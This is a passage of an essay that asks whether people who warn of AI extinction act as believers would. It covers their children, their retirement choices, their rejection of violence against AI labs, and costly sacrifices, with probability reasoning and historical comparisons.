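Even if the calculation is right, the researcher's decision to have a child is poor evidence that she doubts the danger. The same reasoning would require her to give up holidays, friends and most of her salary. Few people live that way for any cause, including doctors who know that another shift would save lives. A critic may say that she ought to do more, but that is a moral criticism and doesn't show that she doubts the danger.

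### Parents who became afraid later

Many frightened parents never faced the choice that the bridge premise describes, because they had their children before they heard of the danger. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report published three weeks after Coxon resigned, begins with Molly Kinder, who saw the warnings on social media while walking home from dropping her children off at elementary school. *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish article about the same parents, adds that Kinder had worked at the Brookings Institution and founded an organization concerned with AI's effects on society. She knew the subject well but said she reacted as a mother.

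Liz Black, a writer who lives outside Philadelphia, thought for a long time about climate change and other problems before deciding to have a child. She had not considered superintelligent machines when her son was born three and a half years ago, but Kalaycı reports that the fear of them is now constantly on her mind. Her decision to have him is not evidence about her present beliefs, because she made it before she held them. The same is true of anyone who became worried about AI after starting a family, so a critic who cites someone's children as evidence should at least check whether the worry came before the decision to have them.

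Having children moved some of these people to act. A mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington to ask her representatives to stop AI development, and Kinder wants mothers to organize against catastrophic risk. Parents have more to lose than most people and may be more likely to protest, whereas the bridge premise implies that having a child is a sign that the parent isn't worried.

Fear can also be invisible from outside. Tangle's *Raised By a Doomer* (2026), a reader's essay, describes a fine autumn day in a London park, with children playing. After six months of reading warnings about AI, the writer put away the phone and took a deep breath to ease a familiar tightness in the throat. A passer-by would have seen somebody enjoying the park, and someone who only partly believed in the danger might have looked the same.

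### Planning to survive

People who think doom is likely often say that they plan for the future in which they live, because that is the only one in which their plans matter. For some decisions this is exactly right. Let p be the chance of doom, and let a and b be the value of two options if the world survives. If doom would make both options equally worthless, the expected advantage of the first over the second is

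(1 − p) × (a − b)

A higher p shrinks this advantage but cannot reverse it. If training as a nurse and training as an accountant are equally long, expensive and pleasant, someone choosing between them should pick the one that would suit her better if the world survives. This holds whether she puts p at 1% or 90%, so a critic cannot infer her forecast from her choice.

The argument fails when one option costs more now. Suppose a long medical degree requires a sacrifice of c today and brings a benefit of b many years later, but only if the world is still there. The degree is worth taking when

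(1 − p) × b > c

The benefit has to be at least 1.11 times the sacrifice at a 10% risk of doom, twice the sacrifice at 50%, and twenty times at 95%. The risk now affects her decision because she makes the sacrifice in every future but gets the benefit in only some of them. Saving for a pension is the same kind of choice.

Much of what parents value about having a child comes early, so they would have some of it even if the world ended soon. But the hardest work also comes early, and one contributor to the LessWrong discussion suggested estimating when the rewards overtake the difficulties. Suppose this takes nine years for a given parent. If the risk of doom is 10% a decade, she has a 91% chance of getting that far, and if it is 50% a decade, she has a 54% chance. Someone who warns about AI risk can therefore almost ignore it when thinking about her own happiness as a parent if her forecast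 is moderate, but not if it is very high.

People who plan to survive can also wrongly expect the world to stay much the same. A warner who expects AI either to kill everyone or to transform the economy should not assume that accountants will still be needed. Wise compared parents today to people in 1750 raising their children to be blacksmiths and shoemakers. She added that it would have been premature to stop teaching those trades then, since factories took a long time to replace them. Mowshowitz advised staying healthy, building up some savings and keeping plans flexible, which is sensible in many futures and looks much like ordinary prudence.

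The most serious mistake would be to use the argument as a reason to ignore the danger. The argument applies only to choices between options that leave p unchanged. When an option would lower p, such as joining a campaign or taking a job in safety research, the possibility that everyone dies is the reason to choose it.

### Two responses to the atomic bomb

People faced similar questions after 1945. C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer and Oxford scholar, answered them in a 1948 essay, *On Living in an Atomic Age*. He told his readers to live as they would have in the sixteenth century, when plague struck London almost every year, or in the age of Viking raids. He argued that they were already going to die, many of them unpleasantly, and that the bomb only added one more way to die early. If it came, he wanted people to be doing "sensible and human things", such as working, teaching, listening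 to music and bathing the children.

Lewis's advice is a good answer to the idea that a believer would abandon ordinary life, since dread would not have stopped a bomb. But his comparison with the plague covers only part of the fear. The plague left survivors to carry on, whereas extinction would leave nobody. Lewis replied that scientists already expected the universe to run down, so everything people had built would eventually come to nothing even without the bomb. His own hope lay outside nature, and readers who don't share his faith may still think that humanity ending in ten years is much worse than it ending in billions. The comparison also offers little guidance to people who can affect the outcome, such as AI researchers, because sixteenth-century Londoners could do almost nothing about plague.

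The physicist Richard Feynman, who had helped build the bomb at Los Alamos, reacted in the opposite way. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he recalls sitting in a New York restaurant soon after the war and working out how far the destruction would reach. When he saw people building a bridge or a road, he thought they were crazy and did not understand that it was useless to make new things. His first wife had died in June 1945, and grief may have contributed to his despair.

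After the Second World War, Richard Feynman thought that building new bridges was pointless because a nuclear war would soon destroy them. Yet he had just taken a job at Cornell University, teaching physics to students who, by his forecast, would have short careers. A critic who knew only about the job would have concluded that he did not believe in the danger. Almost forty years later, he wrote that he had been wrong about the bridges and was glad that other people had had the sense to go ahead.

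The bridges survived, but this does not show that nuclear war was unlikely, since people sometimes survive large risks by luck. Still, Feynman could have seen at the time that a high risk did not make building useless. By the arithmetic used above for a child's life, a bridge designed to last 80 years would give 14 years of use on average even if it had a 50% chance of being destroyed each decade. If ten years of traffic were enough to repay the cost, the builders were right to carry on even if they shared his fears.

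## Whether fear of extinction would justify violence

Some critics think that a person who really expected extinction would attack data centres or the people who run the labs. Since hardly anyone who warns about AI does this, they conclude that the warnings are insincere. Goedecke heard the argument after Coxon resigned and rejects it. He says many AI researchers believe that humanity can survive in the long run only with the help of a superintelligence that shares human values, and that whoever builds one first could stop everyone else. To them, attacking a careful lab would help a careless one. He adds that nobody can bomb every data centre in the world.

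People like Yudkowsky want no lab to build superintelligence, so the belief that a careful lab should win does not explain their restraint. The person who started a LessWrong discussion, *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, said that violence seemed to be "the logical conclusion of their worldview", and counted coordinated cyberattacks as violence. One reply asked the same question about ethical vegans and factory farms, and asked whether anyone expected a different answer. Another respondent had often heard people say that someone else's views implied violence, but had never heard anyone sincerely argue for it.

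The argument's unstated premise is that believing the stakes are enormous commits a person to any means of reducing the danger. Someone who sincerely warns of extinction can reject that premise because she thinks violence would fail, because she thinks killing is wrong even when it succeeds, or because she does not trust her own judgment.

### Whether violence would reduce the danger

In the earlier inequality for a $100 donation, e was the share of the danger that an act would remove. If e is zero, a person has no reason to act, however likely she thinks catastrophe is. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) makes the same point with a parent whose child may have cancer. Killing puppies does not cure cancer, so the parent has no reason to do it, whether she is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis.

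He thinks e is close to zero because everyone in the industry is replaceable. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would appoint someone else. If one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it would have bought. Yudkowsky asks his opponents whether they would conclude that superintelligence was never going to happen if they read that he had been arrested for attacking an AI company's headquarters.

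Many warners want more time, and violence might provide it, but extra time helps only if people can use it, and an attack could interfere with the best use of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warner puts the risk of extinction at 50%, thinks an international agreement would cut it to 10%, and gives the agreement a 20% chance. Her overall estimate of the risk is 42%. If an attack lowered the chance of agreement to 19%, her estimate would rise to 42.4%. With 8 billion people alive, that is 32 million more deaths on average, so high stakes make a backfiring attack worse.

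*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on the same forum, gives reasons to expect such a backfire. China's government would probably refuse to deal with a movement linked to violence. Frightened executives might hurry development, and labs could cite security to justify cancelling outside audits and treating worried employees as suspects. These are guesses, and the post's author admits leaving out the opposing case for fear of being quoted out of context. A commenter doubted that the whole movement would suffer, since radical environmentalists seem to have done little harm to mainstream climate campaigners. *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, argues instead that a small number of arsons and similar acts were enough to introduce the word "ecoterrorist" and make environmentalists in general look more extreme than they are.

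Research on other movements gives some support for peaceful methods. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's book *Why Civil Resistance Works* found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones, but it studied movements for independence or regime change, whose goals are very different from a limit on AI. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. He cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read about protests. Reading about nonviolent protest improved their opinion of the cause (d = 0.25), while reading about violent protest had no reliable effect (d = −0.04). Another commenter objected that few researchers would want to publish a paper showing that violence works, and that victorious movements tend to hide or excuse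 the violence they used.

The evidence that violence backfires is therefore weaker than Yudkowsky suggests. But the critic has to show that someone who sincerely warns of extinction could not reasonably think violence useless, and this research doesn't come close to showing that.

### Believing that killing is wrong

Someone who warns about AI and thinks an attack would work could still refuse to take part, because most moral views forbid killing people for the sake of a larger benefit. A surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy visitor for her organs, but hardly anyone thinks he may do so. If he refuses, no one concludes that he doubts the patients are dying.

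A critic might answer that the visitor threatens nobody, whereas AI developers, if the warnings are right, endanger everyone. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that people with no other recourse can be expected to act in self-defence. But on the usual view, defensive force is justified only if it is necessary and has a reasonable prospect of stopping the threat. If developers are as replaceable as Yudkowsky says, attacking one of them has no such prospect, and it is not necessary while people can still campaign for laws. An attack on a building would also endanger guards and cleaners, who have no say in what the company trains.

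### Rules for people who might be mistaken

Someone who warns of extinction from AI may also follow a rule against violence because they know that a bad argument can feel convincing. One respondent in the LessWrong discussion said that people who think their case is an exception to the taboo on violence are nearly always wrong and nearly always make things worse.

People who bombed abortion clinics believed that they were preventing murder. Suppose that over the years 1,000 people become certain that an act of violence would prevent a disaster, and one of them is right. If they all act, 999 of the attacks will prevent nothing. None of them can tell from the strength of her conviction whether she is the exception, so anyone equally certain should put her chance of being right at about 0.1%.

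Yudkowsky has long held a similar view. When people asked him on Twitter whether terrorism would be worth it if it worked, he denied having said that it would be and pointed to an old essay in which he argues that, among humans, the end does not justify the means.

### A rule kept at the cost of everyone's life

The critic can reply that a rule against violence looks strange once eight billion lives depend on breaking it. Refusing to kill one person to save five is a familiar position, but someone who lets everyone die to avoid doing wrong seems to be acting more from vanity than from principle.

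The reply assumes that the person warning of extinction knows that catastrophe is otherwise certain, that violence would prevent it, and that nothing else would. Nobody knows all three. Hubinger estimates that survival is more likely than not, and even Soares, who is far more pessimistic, does not think extinction is inevitable.

Many philosophers who accept a rule against killing think it gives way when enough lives are at stake. A warner who agrees with them concedes something to the critic, because she refrains from violence only while she believes it would not help. This is why some readers who share Yudkowsky's fears were uneasy that he spent so long arguing that terrorism would fail and so little time arguing that it is wrong. He wrote that a moral answer would satisfy some people and leave others unconvinced, whereas the practical answer should work for everyone. Still, if the warner's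 restraint depends on whether violence would work, the critic has to argue with her about the AI industry rather than about her sincerity.

Other people who warn about AI risk may believe that the rule against violence has no exceptions. That position is hard to defend, but holding it does not show that they doubt their own warnings. Pacifists' refusal to fight in the Second World War did not show that they thought Hitler was harmless.

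### Force used by states

Yudkowsky does support the use of force by governments. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which Time published in March 2023, he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and for governments to track sales of the chips they require. If a country outside the agreement were building a large cluster of chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

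Opponents soon shortened this to a call for "bombing datacenters", a phrase Yudkowsky had not used. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said he wanted the world to threaten to "nuke" countries that continued the research. Yudkowsky's article proposed no such threat, but it did say that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, so Vice's headline was better supported than its summary. Yudkowsky now says that a conventional missile would be enough, and that he regards the taboo against using nuclear weapons first as one of the great achievements of the post-war era. He had once imagined, in an unscripted interview, a treaty that the United States and China would enforce with nuclear weapons. When someone reminded him, he said he didn't remember it, withdrew it and apologized for the phrasing.

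Yudkowsky thinks state force differs from private violence because people can predict and avoid it. A taxpayer knows that he can pay and be left alone. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants Altman to face a law against building superintelligence and to have no other violence to fear. The comparison works well within a country but less well between countries. A state that never signed the treaty has not accepted its rules, and bombing its data centre would be an act of war even if the state had been warned. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether Yudkowsky was proposing a treaty with real enforcement or attacks on countries that stayed out, and his wording allows for both.

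Yudkowsky's proposal is evidence that he believes what he says about extinction. Someone who talked about extinction only to win attention or respect would have little reason to say that preventing it might be worth risking a war, and saying so hurt Yudkowsky's reputation. Critics who find the proposal horrifying can't easily also argue that he doesn't mean it.

### Attacks and responses in 2025 and 2026

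Prosecutors say that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas attacked Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened people at OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was injured. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that he faces two counts of attempted murder in state court, and that police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California has also brought federal charges, and its *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) notes that he is presumed innocent.

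He pleaded not guilty in May. Associated Press (2026) reports that his lawyer blamed a mental health crisis and denied that he wanted to harm anyone, and that the judge granted her request for a psychiatric evaluation. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports that she accused prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder case.

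According to the authorities, the document also said that its author must "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message". If he wrote that, he accepted the critics' premise that violence is the test of a person's sincerity.

Organizations that share the fear of extinction immediately rejected the idea that it would justify violence. The president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous. Altman himself wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

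In an earlier scare in 2025, a former leader of the protest group Stop AI disappeared after indicating that he might use violence against OpenAI. Stop AI had always had an explicit policy of nonviolence. *You can't trust violence* reports that its author, who considers the AI companies criminally reckless, phoned them to warn their security teams. The post calls the attack on Altman's home the first violent incident in the name of AI safety that its author knew of.

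Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) reported in July that violent threats against AI companies were rising and leading to security incidents. In September, protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres (Wilkins, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, 2026). But anger at AI has many causes. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, lists other incidents from April, including a shooting in Indianapolis reportedly linked to a dispute over a data centre and the arrest in Rome of a man allegedly inspired by the Unabomber, who opposed modern technology as a whole. *Beyond Misuse*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, groups the grievances that might lead to violence over AI under the economy, the power of the state and other institutions, and social and personal life. A critic who attributes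 every attack on the industry to fear of extinction will overestimate how often that fear leads to violence.

Some people who want AI to advance faster have taunted those who warn about its risks for staying peaceful. Yudkowsky advises young people tempted by these taunts to ask why an opponent would make them. Someone who thought violence would slow AI down would be afraid to encourage it.

### Other causes, same argument

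In Jain's poll, 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, which amounts to tens of millions of Americans. If sincere belief led to violence, either attacks would be common or nearly all of these people would be misreporting their fears. It is far more plausible that most people who fear a disaster do not become violent. Suppose one in 10,000 people who sincerely warn of extinction would attack someone, and nobody who warns of it insincerely would. Learning that someone who gives this warning is peaceful would then lower an 80% confidence in their sincerity to 79.998%.

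By this argument, other people whose sincerity few critics doubt would also be insincere. Yudkowsky points out that those who feared in 1945 that the spread of nuclear weapons would end in nuclear war did not attack the owners of uranium mines. They built an international system to limit the weapons' spread. Millions of people believe that abortion kills a child, but only a handful have ever bombed a clinic. Even the academic critics who call abortion opponents inconsistent mostly expect much milder actions from them than violence.

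If anything, the argument should be stronger against abortion opponents than against people who fear AI. Yudkowsky observes that a campaigner who gets abortion banned in one state may prevent a thousand abortions a year, and can count that as a success even if every other state allows it. But shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because the other 95% would reach the same result slightly later. So a critic who accepts that peaceful abortion opponents are sincere has even less reason to doubt the sincerity of people who warn about AI peacefully.

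## What costly action proves, and what it does not

Some people who warn about AI risk have given up shares, jobs or food because of their view, without hurting anyone else. Step 3 of the charge, that the warner does not act as a believer would, is hard to maintain against them. But a sacrifice can still be weak evidence of belief if the person gave up less than it seemed or got something in return.

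### What makes an act hard to fake

A costly signal is an act expensive enough that people without the belief or motive behind it would rarely do it. Let c be the price of the act, r the personal reward, such as fame or a book contract, and v the value a believer places on the good she expects the act to do. For someone who does not believe the warning, v is zero, so he acts only if r is greater than c. A believer acts if r + v is greater than c. The act therefore separates them only when

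r < c < r + v

Suppose that resigning in public to warn about AI risk would cost an engineer $300,000, and that she would value the good it did at $500,000 if she believed the warning and at nothing if she didn't. If the attention she received were worth $50,000 to her, she would resign only if she believed the warning. If the attention were worth $400,000, she would resign either way. If it were worth $50,000 but resigning cost $1 million, she would stay either way. In the last two cases, an observer couldn't tell from her choice whether she believed the warning.

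In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich introduced a related idea, "credibility-enhancing displays", which are acts that a person would be unlikely to perform if she did not hold the belief she professes. Henrich argued that language makes it easy to mislead people, so learners protect themselves by watching whether speakers act on what they say. Someone who claims that a strange mushroom is safe can make the claim credible by eating it. Eating it is no sacrifice for someone who believes the claim, but a liar would expect to be poisoned. Harold Camping's followers gave such a display when they chose $5 now over $500 later.

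Henrich's theory explains why people adopt beliefs, including false ones. Eating the mushroom tests the claim as well as the speaker's sincerity, because onlookers can see whether she falls ill. A researcher who gives up her shares because she fears AI shows what she expects but does not test whether she is right.

### What people have given up

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement. According to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement and is quoted in Futurism, it forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their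 vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Early reports said that Kokotajlo had surrendered his shares. But Getahun reports that after Piper's article appeared, Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it. Altman also promised that the company would not take vested equity from people who refused to sign, which implies that Kokotajlo kept his. Kokotajlo's refusal is still strong evidence, because he expected to lose the money when he made the decision. Coxon resigned before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he could not hope to keep it.

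The refusal later made Kokotajlo well known, but he could hardly have counted on that while the agreement was secret. His refusal most directly shows how much he wanted to be free to criticize OpenAI. Someone who thought the company dishonest but harmless might want that too, though few people would risk most of their family's wealth for it. In an online discussion of his case, one participant suggested that donors repay some of his loss to encourage others to refuse such agreements. That would probably work, but each refusal would be weaker evidence of belief because it would cost the person less.

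Geoffrey Hinton gave up less when he left Google in 2023. He was 75, Google had bought his company for $44 million about a decade earlier, and he said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. He might have retired regardless of his views on AI. His remark that part of him regretted his life's work is better evidence of his concern, because he was already famous for that work and had little to gain by casting doubt on it.

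In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other labs did. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons, while Reichstadter continued for several weeks. A hunger strike works only through publicity, so a sincere protester and an attention-seeker would both welcome reporters. But the hunger and the danger to health make attention-seeking a less likely motive, since there are easier ways to get into the news.

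Private changes usually attract less attention. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* describes several from 2023. Joshua Clymer had taken a gap year from Columbia University to work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and did not expect to return. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was not contributing to his 401(k). Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, were not saving for their two children's college education and had decided on an unusually expensive holiday.

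Not all of these people were preparing for extinction. Hendrycks wanted money he could reach quickly in a disaster, which assumes he would survive it. The Korineks expected AI to become smarter than most humans, which could make college a poor investment even if nobody died. Clymer mentioned wanting to help prevent a catastrophe, but he also expected AI to replace most jobs within two decades. Their choices are good evidence that they expected AI to become very powerful, but weaker evidence that they expected it to kill everyone.

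Shelters raise the same problem. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team in 2023 that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI. According to Fortune (2025), which cites excerpts from the book *Empire of AI*, he thought governments would want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection. A bunker might help against a raid or a war, but it would do little against a superintelligence that wanted everyone dead. Sutskever was also describing a plan, which costs less than buying or building a bunker and is weaker evidence of fear. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) reports that tech workers have since been buying bunkers, although rich people also buy shelters because they fear nuclear war or a pandemic.

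### Why these cases cannot show how common sincerity is

People hear about such sacrifices because they are unusual. Suppose 1,000 people publicly warn about AI risk, and reporters find 20 who have given up a great deal, all of them sincere. Any number of the other 980 might be sincere too, so the share who are sincere could be anything from 2% to 100%.

OpenAI's exit agreement also hid some of the evidence. An employee who resigned out of fear, but signed because her family needed the money, could not publicly criticize the company or explain why she was silent, so she would have looked like someone who left for an ordinary reason.

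Critics miss other changes because they do not look for them. A contributor to an online forum wrote that they now expected powerful AI about twenty years sooner than they had a few months earlier. They had sought counselling, taken antidepressants, moved their career towards AI and begun donating only to work on existential risk. They were still saving for retirement, so a critic who looked only at their pension would have thought nothing had changed.

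In November, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong readers, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* The first two replies both argued against stopping. One respondent was trying to be more careful with money, and pointed out that even someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%. Two replies, like a few newspaper profiles, cannot establish how many people who warn about AI make sacrifices because of it. To estimate that, researchers would have to take a random sample of those people, find out what each had given up, and compare them with similar people who do not fear AI.

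### The pension that Daniel Ellsberg turned down

In the earlier example, certainty that an expert was sincere raised a listener's estimate of the risk only from 11.9% to 13.6%. No sacrifice by the expert could raise his estimate further, because he would still have to allow for the chance that she was wrong.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, once acted on a belief that was sincere but wrong. In the late 1950s he joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his recollection that he and his colleague Alain Enthoven, both in their late twenties, didn't join RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan because they did not believe they had a chance of collecting on it.

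The more generous the plan, the stronger the evidence their refusal provides about what they believed. Suppose each dollar Ellsberg paid in would have bought retirement income that he valued at $5, provided he lived to receive it. Refusing would then make financial sense only if he was at least 80% sure that he would not live that long. The refusal also suggests that the analysts' worry was sincere. RAND paid them well to worry about nuclear war, and Ellsberg's starting salary matched the highest his father had ever earned, which could have been a reason to pretend. But an analyst who was only pretending would have taken the pension as well as the salary.

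His fear rested largely on the "missile gap". Secret American estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers before they could retaliate. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. In Truthdig's interview *Daniel Ellsberg*, he recalls that he learned the number through a breach of security and could not share it with RAND. So colleagues who had not heard it could go on sincerely fearing a Soviet lead that did not exist.

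Ellsberg died in 2023, aged 92, so he could have drawn the pension for decades. Neither his survival nor that of the bridges Feynman thought useless shows by itself that the two men overestimated the danger. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. But Ellsberg had expected war so soon mainly because of the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead that did not exist.

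Ellsberg went on fearing nuclear war for other reasons. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) describes reading, in the spring of 1961, a top-secret estimate of how many people American war plans would kill. The military expected up to 325 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China, and about 600 million in all. He concluded that there was no realistic hope that the weapons would stay unused. In *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) quote him as saying it was "very unlikely" that humanity would survive nuclear weapons and its other dangers. Yet at 87 he was preparing for the paperback edition of his book and having his files digitized. Someone who knew only about these projects would probably have thought he was an optimist.

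A sincere mistake can also do harm. *Are you really in a race?* argues that experts who believed in the missile gap helped bring the American build-up forward by about five years. It compares them with the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project to beat Hitler to an atomic bomb, although he had decided against a large bomb programme in June 1942. Its author has heard people who work on AI risk talk about pensions just as Ellsberg did, and fears that they will one day join a race against a rival who isn't racing. Their willingness to work without pay would not show that the rival was racing.

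### When both kinds of conduct count against a warner

Soares stopped paying into his retirement account, as Gioino reported, which is one of the things critics say a believer would do. Some of the coverage treated this as another reason to dismiss him. Wilkins (2026), in the Futurism article *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, calls him a "prolific doom-monger" and his warnings a "schtick". Wilkins adds that such stories have brought Soares and Yudkowsky media appearances, book deals and access to politicians.

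The headline describes Soares as "so sure" that everyone is going to die, which overstates his forecast. It is also inconsistent with the article, because if his warnings were an act, he would not be sure at all. Futurism had been more generous in October 2025, when its *Just in Case* described many worried people in the AI industry as acting on their stated beliefs.

Some critics call the AI safety movement a cult and cite its members' unusual lives as proof, though Wilkins does not call Soares a cult member. Caplan makes the opposite complaint, that people who took doom seriously would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. These complaints come from different people, so the critics are not necessarily contradicting themselves. But a reader who accepts both will think someone who warns about AI is less sincere however she lives, which violates probability theory.

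Yudkowsky named the relevant rule "conservation of expected evidence". Before looking at a piece of evidence, a person can work out what he would believe after each possible result. The average of those probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, has to equal the probability he holds now. If H is the claim and E is the conduct he is about to check, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + P(not E) × P(H if not E)

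So if E would lower the probability of H, its absence must raise it, as in the earlier case of the warner with children.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people warn about AI risk and 800 of them are sincere. Suppose also that 30% of the sincere people and 5% of the others make a large sacrifice.

| | Sincere | Insincere | Share who are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a large sacrifice | 240 | 10 | 96% |
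| Live normally | 560 | 190 | 74.7% |
| All warners | 800 | 200 | 80% |

An observer who starts at 80% should therefore move up to 96% on learning of a sacrifice and down to 74.7% on learning that there was none. Since a quarter of the warners made a sacrifice, the average is 0.25 × 96% + 0.75 × 74.7%, or 80%. Suppose a critic also starts at 80% and would also drop to 74.7% on learning that there was no sacrifice, but would drop to 60% on learning of one, because he regards it as a stunt. His average is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 74.7%, or 71%, so that should have been his estimate before he knew anything about how the warner lived.

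When there are more than two possibilities, the rule allows a critic to distrust both people who live entirely as before and people who go on hunger strike outside an office, while trusting those who quietly give a tenth of their income to safety research. But he must then say what conduct would reassure him, and be reassured when he finds it.

A better reply is that the two kinds of conduct are evidence about different things. An ordinary life may suggest that the warner does not mean what she says, while a drastic change may suggest that she means it but has poor judgment. A critic can hold both views without breaking the rule. A listener should care about both sincerity and judgment, because an expert's warning is worth little if she is lying or easily carried away.

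But the rule applies to each question separately. If giving up a pension makes a warner's judgment look worse, keeping one must make it look better, and critics who attack people for living normally rarely credit them with good sense. The rule also applies to the claim that a warner is both sincere and sound. Suppose the critic thinks that 60% of warners who live normally have sound judgment, compared with 45% of those who make large sacrifices, and that within each group judgment is unrelated to sincerity. Using the shares in the table, the chance that a warner is both sincere and sound is 44.4% before the critic knows how she lives. It rises to 44.8% if he learns that she lives normally and falls to 43.2% if he learns that she has made a large sacrifice.

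A critic who finds Soares's forecast foolish should also avoid counting that fault twice. His decision to stop contributing to his retirement account is further evidence of poor judgment only if it was a poor response to the forecast, and it need not be for a person with other means of support. By contrast, someone who warned about AI, put the risk at 5%, and borrowed against her house to pay for a last holiday would be showing poor judgment even by her own estimate.

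Wilkins also points out that experts disagree about whether an AI apocalypse is even possible, which is a reason to question the forecast regardless of how Soares lives.
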